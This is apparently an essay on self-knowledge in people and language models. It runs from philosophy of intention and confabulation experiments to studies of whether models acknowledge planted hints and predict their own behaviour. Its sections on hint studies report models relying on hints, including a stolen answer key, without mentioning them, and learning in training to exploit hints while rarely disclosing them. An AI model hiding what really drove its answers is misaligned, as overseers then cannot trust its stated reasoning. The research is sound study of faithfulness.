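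Shepherd makes a similar point about an experiment in which participants chose which index finger to move after hearing a click. On some trials, the click came with a magnetic pulse to a motor area of the brain. Of the participants who moved within 200 milliseconds, 80 percent moved the finger on the opposite side from the pulse, and they reported no awareness of its influence. Those who took longer showed no such bias. Carruthers takes the experiment as evidence that people wrongly believe they have decided. Shepherd replies that the pulse may have tipped participants who were already close to deciding. All decisions presumably have some unconscious causes, so finding one doesn't show there was no decision.

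Timothy Wilson's experiments with Richard Nisbett are the best-known evidence that people misidentify the causes of their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wilson later acknowledged that the results concern unconscious sources of decisions and leave open how well people know their current states. So if a file agent says "No, the policy is to keep backups for thirty days", and an experimenter shows that a stray word in a log caused the choice, the agent's explanation was wrong, but its "no" may still have been right.

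This defence has limits. Vierkant (2015) notes in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?* that decisions are supposed to cause actions. If an influence the person is unaware of seems to produce the action, and the conscious episode seems to make little difference, anyone who calls that episode a decision needs to show what it contributes.

### Whether "I'll do it" is the decision

Peter Carruthers argues that a conscious thought such as "I'll do it" is never the decision. He claims that a genuine decision ends deliberation, leaving nothing more to work out about whether to act. In his view, a sentence in inner speech doesn't do this, because unconscious processes still have to interpret it as a decision, which gives the person the belief that she has decided. This belief must then combine with a standing desire to do what she has decided to do before she is set to act. So the sentence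 is one of the causes of the action, but it comes too early to be the decision. He concludes that the real decision is unconscious and that she has to infer it.

Vierkant gives an everyday case that fits this. Someone tells herself to get up now, then turns over and snoozes for another five minutes. Her apparent decision had not settled what she would do. But such cases are unusual and don't show that every decision works like this. Alfred Mele thinks conscious intentions clearly do sometimes lead directly to movement, though Vierkant finds no positive argument for this in Mele's reply.

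Shepherd objects in more detail that, on leading accounts, an intention already moves a person to act, so the person needs no further desire to do what they have decided. Carruthers also takes the extra belief and desire from a theory by Keith Frankish, where they explain how intentions about the future work. Shepherd sees no reason to think that getting up right now requires them. This objection applies less to the file agent, whose "no" is about what it will do an hour later. That answer also becomes part of the transcript, and the network processes it again before the agent acts, so Carruthers's account could fit a language model rather well even if it is wrong about people.

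Vierkant's own reply is that "settling a question" has two senses. In the conscious sense, a person has settled whether to get up when she sincerely takes the question to be closed. In the executive sense, she has settled it when she is in fact set to get up without further deliberation. Carruthers has shown at most that a person can do the one without the other. Vierkant thinks both senses contribute to the concept of intention, and he leaves open two ways of combining them:

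- Consciously settling the question is enough for an intention, even if some intentions then lack their usual push towards action. There is a precedent in work on delusions. Patients with Capgras syndrome, who believe that an impostor has replaced their partner, don't normally call the police, but some philosophers still count this as a belief.
- An intention requires settling the question in the executive sense, and consciously settling it only makes this likely. A person could then know her conscious decision in a special way, but she would have to infer that she had the intention.

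Moran's account can stay much as it is if the first of these is right, but it would need to change if the second is. The executive sense clearly matters more to someone who wants the backups kept, whatever we call an intention.

It may be more useful to ask how much difference the announcement makes. Shepherd imagines that consciously agreeing to get off the couch raises the chance that unconscious processes will form the intention to 0.9. He suggests that this might justify calling the whole process a conscious decision, provided that "rogue" processes don't commonly overrule what the person agreed to. But the figure means little without knowing how likely the person was to get up without agreeing to. Agreeing made no difference if she would have got up nine times in ten anyway, but a large one if she would have got up only one time in ten. Experimenters can't easily measure that baseline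 in a person, who can't be in the same situation twice, but they can run copies of a model from the same starting point.

### Reading oneself, and keeping one's word

Carruthers's argument about decisions is part of a broader view, *self-interpretation*, which holds that people know their own attitudes in much the same way that they know other people's. He proposes that a single mindreading system provides both kinds of knowledge, and that it evolved for understanding others before people came to use it on themselves. The system has more evidence in one's own case, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but it still has to interpret that evidence. Krista Lawlor's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is a woman who finds herself thinking "have another" beside her son's crib. She has to work out whether this expresses a real wish for another child or an idle daydream,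 perhaps by imagining a newborn in her arms and noticing how she feels.

Carruthers cites an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, which Shepherd describes. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters together moved a cursor around a screen showing about fifty objects, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on an object that one of the words had named. Participants then rated how far they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. They rated forced stops at about 44 when the word came thirty seconds before the stop and about 60 when it came five seconds before. Carruthers thinks participants' mindreading systems inferred a decision to stop there because the participants had just been thinking of the object.

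The result suggests that people's sense of having intended something depends partly on circumstantial evidence. It is weaker evidence about ordinary decisions, because stops that participants were free to make scored only about 56. As Shepherd argues, that score looks more like a sign that participants were confused about what, if anything, they had decided.

In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, Victoria McGeer argues that people have authority over their attitudes mainly because they make them, rather than because they detect states that already exist. She takes up a thought experiment of Moran's about a person who perceives her own mind with perfect accuracy but cannot influence it. This person would never be wrong about herself, but she would be a spectator of her own life. On McGeer's account, when somebody asks what you think or want, you consider what attitude is appropriate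 in the circumstances, commit yourself to displaying it, and then bring your actions into line with what you said. If they don't match, you can retract what you said, apologise, explain yourself, or change what you do.

Other people help sustain this. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares it to chess. If your opponent makes a nonsensical move, you assume that one of you has made a mistake and needs correcting, instead of trying to work out what private rules they are following. People likewise hold one another to what they say about themselves, and they learn to hold themselves to it.

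One objection is that knowledge normally depends on the thing known. You know where your dog is only if your belief would be different if the dog were somewhere else. On McGeer's view, the thing known largely depends on the belief instead, as it does for a file agent that commits itself by answering.

### Four conditions on a learned agent

The following is an argument about what the thesis would require of a trained model, not a finding about any model. Even a person's reasoning about whether to go to a party may not determine whether she goes, though we naturally assume it does. Shah and Velleman describe someone who concludes through reasoning that her plane won't crash but still believes it will. Peacocke uses such failures against Moran's account in *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*. When a person wrongly assumes that her deliberation has settled her attitude, a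 close observer may know what she believes better than she does.

There is less reason to make this assumption about a model. Training could teach it how to talk about deleting files from one set of examples and how to delete them from another. For the thesis to give a model true reports that also show what it would have done unasked, four conditions seem necessary:

1. Engagement: the question about intention sets off the same process that selects the action.
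2. Uptake: the answer reaches that process, or limits what it can choose.
3. Persistence: the result lasts until the time of action, unless something relevant prompts the agent to reconsider.
4. Non-interference: asking the question doesn't change the choice.

To see what each condition contributes, suppose again that a user asks the file agent whether it intends to delete the old backups, and the agent says no.

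Engagement makes the answer change when the choice would. If only engagement fails, the "no" comes from a separate habit of saying what careful assistants say. The answer is true only by luck, because the process that selects commands would have kept the backups anyway. If the company shortened its retention period from thirty days to seven, so that this process would choose to delete the backups, the agent would still say no. That answer would be false unless it bound the agent, in which case asking would have changed what happens to the backups.

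A failure of uptake is easiest to see when the choice is close. Suppose that, from the same starting point, the agent would delete the backups in three runs out of ten. It considers the question properly, decides to keep them and says no. But a second copy of the same model, which has the same instructions but no record of the conversation, does the cleaning up. That copy makes the choice afresh and deletes the backups three times in ten. More generally, if each run independently chooses deletion with probability $p$, the answer and the action will disagree with probability

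$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 42 percent when $p$ is 0.3. If $p$ is close to 0 or 1, the two will nearly always agree even without uptake, because the same reasons lead both copies to the same choice. Good agreement on easy cases is therefore poor evidence that the agent is acting on a decision it made earlier.

Persistence can fail even if the agent acts on its answer at first. Suppose that for forty minutes it passes over the backups whenever it looks for files to remove. Then its software shortens the transcript to make room for new text, and the exchange about the backups is lost. When the disk fills up, the agent decides from scratch and deletes them. Its "no" was true when it gave it, but the user was wrong to rely on it. The agent never reconsidered its decision, so this isn't an ordinary change of mind. Intentions in Bratman's sense are supposed to persist unless the agent reconsiders them.

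An agent with this weakness could still warn the user about it. Vierkant describes a gambler who decides not to gamble tonight, although she knows from experience that she probably will. She can honestly report both her intention and her forecast. The file agent could similarly say that it intends to keep the backups but tends to lose track of such decisions in long sessions.

Suppose only non-interference fails. The agent is about to delete the backups as part of a routine clean-up when the user asks whether it will. The agent infers from the question that the user cares about the backups, so it decides to keep them, answers no, and keeps them. Its answer is true of what it intends as it answers, and the thesis covers only that. The user would be wrong to infer that the agent would have kept the backups without being asked, and if the user doesn't ask next week, the agent will delete them.

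The first three conditions therefore matter to anyone who wants to rely on the answer, while non-interference matters mainly to someone using the answer to learn how the agent behaves when nobody asks. Shah and Velleman worried that reasoning about a question could alter the state one wants to know about. Researchers can check for this in a model, in a way they can't with a person, by asking one copy the question, leaving another copy alone, and comparing what the two do.

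An agent that meets all four conditions could still be wrong about why it kept the backups. The conditions connect its answer to its choice, but none requires the agent to have a record of what caused the choice.

### What an experiment should find

The philosophers were writing about people, so applying their views to models takes some extrapolation. The views lead to different expectations, but simple experiments won't always distinguish them. If an experimenter changes the retention period and the agent can read the new policy, its answer should change under either view, because an agent that decides the matter itself and one that interprets itself well would both take the policy into account.

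A better experiment would change the choice without leaving evidence in the text, for example by training the agent into an odd habit of deleting backups on Fridays. If asked on a Friday whether it will delete the backups, an agent that answers by deciding should say yes, while one that interprets itself should keep saying no until it has evidence of the habit.

The reverse experiment would change the evidence but not the choice. Experimenters could insert "I'll clear out the old backups" into the agent's reasoning text, after checking that the line doesn't change what the agent does. Self-interpretation predicts that the agent will then tend to say yes when asked whether it will clear out the backups, just as the participants who had recently heard a word gave higher ratings. An agent that answers by deciding should still say no. Self-interpretation also predicts that a second model reading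 the same text will do about as well at saying what the agent intends. For a fair test, the second model must see the reasoning text, since Carruthers grants that people have their own inner speech as evidence.

McGeer's view is mostly about what happens after the agent answers. If a model regulates itself as she thinks people do, then copies that have said they will keep the backups should keep them more often than copies that nobody asked. The transparency thesis also predicts this, since deciding is supposed to affect action. Changing the agent's "no" to "yes" in the transcript would distinguish the two views, but only if its decision left some trace besides the word. Unlike the transparency thesis, McGeer's view also predicts that an agent that has broken its word will retract, explain or restore the files once somebody points this out, and that regular correction will make its words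 and actions match better over time.

To test Carruthers's claim about announcements, experimenters would have to intervene between the announcement and the action. They could leave "I'll keep them" in place and weaken the model's tendency to act on its own earlier statements. If the announcement affects the action only through further reasoning about what the agent has decided, it should now have much less effect. If it expresses a decision that already controls the action, the agent should mostly act as before. Evidence that a model commits to a choice before stating it would fit Carruthers's claim that the decision is separate from the announcement, but it would not show that the agent had to infer its decision, because the statement could still depend directly on the earlier commitment.

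None of these views gives the agent a way to recover an arbitrary choice it has already made, such as which of two equally good backup sets to discard. Interpreting itself would work no better than deciding again, because the agent has no evidence to interpret. On McGeer's view, the agent would also be guessing, though it should then discard the set it named. Only the inner-sense view predicts reliably correct answers.

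## Planting an influence and asking for the reason

To test whether an agent can say why it did something, an experimenter has to know the real reason independently, and one way is to supply it. Suppose a hundred copies of the file agent read the same log, and 30 of them delete the old backups. The experimenter adds a line calling the backups "stale" and runs another hundred copies, of which 70 delete them. If the line never discourages a copy from deleting, 40 of those 70 would not have deleted the backups without it. The experimenter then asks the 70 copies why they deleted the backups and counts how many mention the line.

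If every agent explained its action accurately, only 57 percent would cite the line, because 30 of the 70 would have deleted the backups anyway. The experimenter also needs to know what the agents say when the line has no effect. Otherwise, an agent that always cited the line would look very self-aware.

Psychologists were using this design on people long before there were language models to try it on.

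### Stockings, cords and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which interviewers, posing as consumer researchers, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". These denials make it unlikely that people had left position out just to keep their answers short.

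Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually look along a row and hold off from choosing the first things they see. If so, the order in which people looked affected their choice, and a shopper who denied that position itself influenced her was arguably right, though she still had no idea why she had picked that pair.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a puzzle that Norman Maier set in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered about the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a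 third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier showed some people a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord, before the helpful one, a moving cord. All of them said the useless cue had helped and the helpful one had played no part. This casts doubt even on the explanations of other people who correctly named the moving cord, since they too may have just picked the cause that seemed most likely.

In another of the studies, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Students hardly ever gave the word pairs as a reason, though they could remember nearly all of them. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

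About half of the students who gave an expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may have been correct. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence, when asked about it directly, by an estimate of the number actually influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent across the eight target words, so students never reported the influence of some cues and reported the influence of others much more often than it occurred.

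Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But their own guesses about which influences would work were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

### The outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson studied where people's explanations come from by comparing them with outsiders' answers, since errors alone don't show the source. The fullest comparison was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. Then they said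 how each factor had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, answered general questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports correlated poorly with the true effects (−0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility), and the outsiders' guesses did about as badly. Yet the readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses agreed on all four ratings, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99.

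The groups' shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than their shared successes, because two students working separately may well both get a sum right but probably won't make the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same theories about what makes people likeable or flexible. The shared theory about intelligence happened to be right, so both groups were right about intelligence.

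They therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers could say from a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of introspection in models. Nisbett and Wilson wanted similar controls in studies of experts. If a stockbroker says how heavily she weighs a company's growth, researchers should compare her answer with how heavily she thinks a colleague weighs it, or with what her teachers told her to do.

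Each correlation in the Bellows experiment compares averages over only five details. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody could know whether the coffee had affected her. The averages would also hide a reader who correctly reported an unusual reaction. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests concluded that readers did have some access to their reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement between subjects and observers is a confounded measure of whether subjects have access. This objection is fair for the intelligence ratings, where a reader with perfect access would also have agreed with a well-informed observer, but it is weaker where both groups made the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

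In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson already counted a person's plans among the things she knows better than any observer does. Wilson later narrowed their claim about causes too. In a 2002 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that people have privileged access to the causes of a response to the extent that the conscious self caused it, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases". This concession is hard to apply, because the people at the stocking table presumably felt that they were choosing consciously.

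### Explaining a choice one never made

Psychologists can also change the outcome of a choice instead of its cause. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26 percent.

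Most people gave reasons. One person who had picked a blonde woman said she chose her for her dark hair, and reasons like this can't have come from the original choice. Others must have come from it, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face said she liked the smile. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations for switched and unswitched photographs equally confident, detailed and emotional. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that people weren't just afraid to say something odd was going on.

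The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had 180 supermarket customers taste two jams and smell two teas. The jars had a lid at each end, which let the researchers secretly swap the contents. Customers detected about a third of the swaps, even when a remark that the second taste was stronger or sweeter counted as detection. They detected no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

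When people explain a choice they didn't make, their explanation can't have come from the process of choosing. Because people explained their real choices and the switched ones so similarly, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal even when no photograph has been switched. But similar explanations can have different sources. The experiment also doesn't show that people didn't know which face they preferred while they were choosing. By the time they explained themselves, they were looking at the wrong photograph, and they may have remembered little about the choice beyond having made it.

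### Planted hints in language models

Turpin and colleagues applied the design to language models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, similar to the stocking study, they put several worked multiple-choice examples before a question and ordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) for the new question even when it was wrong, and gave other grounds for it in their written reasoning. Across this and other biases, such as a user suggesting an answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

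Those models wrote brief reasoning because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, and it seemed possible that this longer text would be more candid. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment on newer models, summarises the original results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length was not a sign of candour.

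Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for answers they could get by using a hint. The models learned to use the hint but typically mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. A model rewarded only for its answers can therefore learn to rely on something without learning to mention it.

### The rates in 2026

Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 20 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model. One of the hints only moved the wrong answer to position (A). It rarely worked, but this is little evidence about Turpin's bias, because the questions came without worked examples and so gave the models no pattern to pick up.

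The other five hints, all pieces of text, changed the answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning text as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time in the 2025 study and 74.8 percent of the time in Young's. Most of that rise may come from differences between the studies. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Comparisons within Young's study are safer because the questions, hints and judge are the same. In that study, the newer DeepSeek model acknowledged hints more often than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than its predecessor QwQ-32B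 (68.3 percent versus 56.3). This suggests that newer models acknowledge hints more often, though the evidence is only two pairs of models.

How often they are found to do so depends heavily on the scoring method. Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search, and a panel of three other models judged the cases the search didn't settle.

| Hint | What the prompt added | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the search and panel |
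|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that give this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

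The professor's opinion is among the least acknowledged hints in one column and the most acknowledged in the other. The keyword search accepted any reasoning text that contained a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view, includes a plan to check it, and then supports the same answer on apparently independent grounds would pass the search, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not count it as acknowledging the hint. A better search wouldn't resolve the difficulty of deciding what counts as admitting an influence.

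Planted hints may also be becoming less useful for studying the strongest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models fall for such cues less often as they improve, which leaves researchers with fewer influenced answers to study. They cite Anthropic's statement, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning text was faithful. Young's influence rates show that planted hints still influenced open models often enough to study in early 2026. But even a model that resists every planted hint could be influenced by things researchers haven't thought to test.

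### What silence about a cause can mean

Suppose the line in the log made the file agent delete the backups, but the agent explains only that the disk was nearly full. It may have left the line out because the user wanted a short answer, or because it picked up a habit in training of not mentioning things that make it look careless. Or the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about the line's effect. The design gives all three cases the same score, though they are very different and the first may not be a fault at all.

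It is often reasonable to leave things out of an explanation, because every event has countless causes and a full list would be useless. The agent could not have deleted anything if the server had been switched off, but an explanation of the deletion needn't mention that. How much an omission matters depends, as with intentions, on the comparison that the question implies. The full disk explains why the agent deleted anything at all, but only the line in the log explains why it chose the backups. In the hint studies, the experimenters know that the model chose one answer without the hint and another with it, but they don't ask the model about that difference. Asking "Would you have given the same answer without the professor's opinion?" would be fairer, and closer to what the interviewers did at the stocking table.

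In Young's study, a keyword count found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The counts do show that the models had often registered the hint, and that a user who saw only the final answer would usually not learn of it. However, final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it is embarrassing. The table is also evidence against the idea that models simply hide misconduct, because by Claude Sonnet 4's count they acknowledged the stolen answer key and the grader most often. Similarly, in work by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent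 of helpful ones.

Ignorance is the most natural explanation for one inaccurate self-report, because the model had nothing to hide. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using a more readable approximation of the network to follow which internal features affected which others. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

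Here the researchers found a cause by looking inside the network rather than planting one, so the case doesn't depend on the model falling for a trick. The model had no obvious reason to conceal how it adds. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying the 1 and presumably none of its own two paths, so if it drew its explanation from a general theory of how people add, it would give exactly this one. However, the case covers only one kind of problem in one model, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. When a model works through a sum in writing, later steps can depend on the written ones, and its account of the method may then be accurate. Researchers can test for this dependence by cutting the reasoning text short, or adding mistakes to it, and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did so with Claude models and found, as Young reports, that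 the dependence varied considerably from task to task.

### What a stranger could have said

A model could acknowledge hints at a high rate without any special insight into its own choices, because the hints in Young's experiment are in plain view in the prompt. Anyone who read a question with an answer key attached, and saw a strong model give the wrong answer listed in that key, could guess that the key had influenced it. Neither Young nor the two earlier hint studies asked a second model to make that guess, so even the 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale could reflect inference from the prompt and the answer, without access to the model's own processing. The missing comparison matters less for the low scores, because an explanation that omits the cause of an answer is incomplete whether or not a second model could have guessed that cause.

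Young's figures also leave out cases where the hint didn't change the answer, so a model that said "the professor's view influenced me" every time it saw such a hint would score 100 percent. To show that the acknowledgements reflect the hint's actual influence, researchers would need to find that models make them less often when the hint makes no difference.

Mayne and colleagues did compare models with outsiders, though without planting hints. They asked 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, for yes-or-no judgements on cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for an explanation of each. Another model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. If an explanation reveals what the first model was going by, the predictor should guess better after reading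 it. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If reading the explanations raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the predictor has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the gain is 30 percent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent.

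Any sensible remarks about heart disease might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictor's gains fell for every family, by between 1.7 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5. The Gemma models' own explanations therefore had a small advantage, even though these models write no reasoning text. Models that do write it might have the advantage only because they can consult it.

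So models were slightly better than strangers at explaining the models' decisions, whereas Nisbett and Bellows's readers were no better than strangers at explaining their own. But the strangers' explanations produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain, so most of what made the explanations useful was general knowledge about the subject. The rest needn't come from access to the particular decision either. A model that has learned to treat age as very important in heart disease will tend to weigh age heavily and mention it, even if it writes its explanation without any information about how it judged this patient. That would be a kind of self-knowledge about its dispositions, and it could be useful, but it wouldn't tell a user what decided a particular case.

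Some explanations were worse than none. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle implied that the victims' sex was irrelevant, so anyone who relied on it would have predicted that the model would carry on again.

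The outsiders in Mayne and colleagues' study also had little information, only the case and the model's one answer to it. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of the model's earlier judgements might have noticed how much weight it gives to age, or that it spares women, and could perhaps have explained its decisions better than the model did.

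## Comparing what models say they will do with what they do

A user who asks the file agent about the backups mostly wants to know what it will do. Researchers can check the model's forecast by letting it act. They can also train a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and see which model better predicts what the first will do. Most later studies respond to an experiment of this kind in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024).

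### A rival with the same record

Binder and colleagues gave a model a short prompt, such as a request to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they asked it to suppose it had received that prompt and to name the second character of its response. If the model continued the list with "Togo", the correct forecast was "o". Asking about a property of the response kept the model from ignoring the hypothetical and continuing the list. The models had to forecast without writing any reasoning first.

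At first, the models predicted their own replies little better than they would have by always guessing the most common reply to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt not in the training set. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

To test whether the model was using anything beyond these examples, they trained other models on the same number of examples of the same behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent, so the gap didn't come from one model being the better forecaster. More examples didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's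 accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed its answers to many prompts but included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent. The forecasts should shift this way if the model was recomputing its answer rather than relying on a stored description of itself. Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism like this, which they call self-simulation, in which the model works out internally what it would say and then finds the second character of that answer.

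Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't beat the baseline guess when asked about the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. A network may be able to compute one word internally before it writes anything, but probably not a whole review. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent. The models' advantage was real but mainly covered short answers, which anyone could learn more reliably by giving the model the prompt.

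### Strangers, siblings and twins

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, design and much else. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that a model might therefore predict its own behavior better than a very different model can, even without special access to its own workings. A closely related model might predict that behavior just as well.

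They tested this on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For pairs of sentences such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, they measured how much more probable each model found the first:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. They compared each model's stated preferences with the preferences shown in every model's probabilities, including its own. In general, the more alike two models were, the better the statements of one matched the probabilities of the other. After allowing for this similarity, the researchers found that a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than expected. Even the strongest correlation was weak, at no more than 0.25. A second experiment, about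 which of two words should come next, had the same result, even for strings of random words with no right answer.

This shows that Binder and colleagues needed a more similar model for comparison, but it doesn't show that their result would disappear with one. The 21 models had not been trained to predict themselves, and Binder's models had needed that training. Asking a model which sentence is better English is also not quite the same as asking which one it would write, since people can truthfully call a sentence ungrammatical and still say things like it every day.

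Testing whether a model predicts itself better than a near-twin does also measures privileged access but not grounding. Two almost identical copies of the file agent that both forecast by recomputing their choices would fail the test, even though each copy's forecast would depend on its own way of choosing. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think the results show any explicit awareness of their own processing.

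Song and colleagues got a clearer result later in 2025, in experiments on temperature that they ran to support their stricter definition of introspection. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, an ordinary or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Another model that saw only the request and the sentence judged the temperature as well as the writer did, and neither beat chance. The models were evidently judging the style of the sentence. But temperature is a poor test of whether models can access their internal states in general, because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The network's only evidence of the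 temperature was the words already picked.

Later comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. On claims about either model, the other did as well as the model itself. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues, as described earlier, found a small advantage for models' own explanations. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, also found that, on average, models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, though the study didn't control for how similar the models were.

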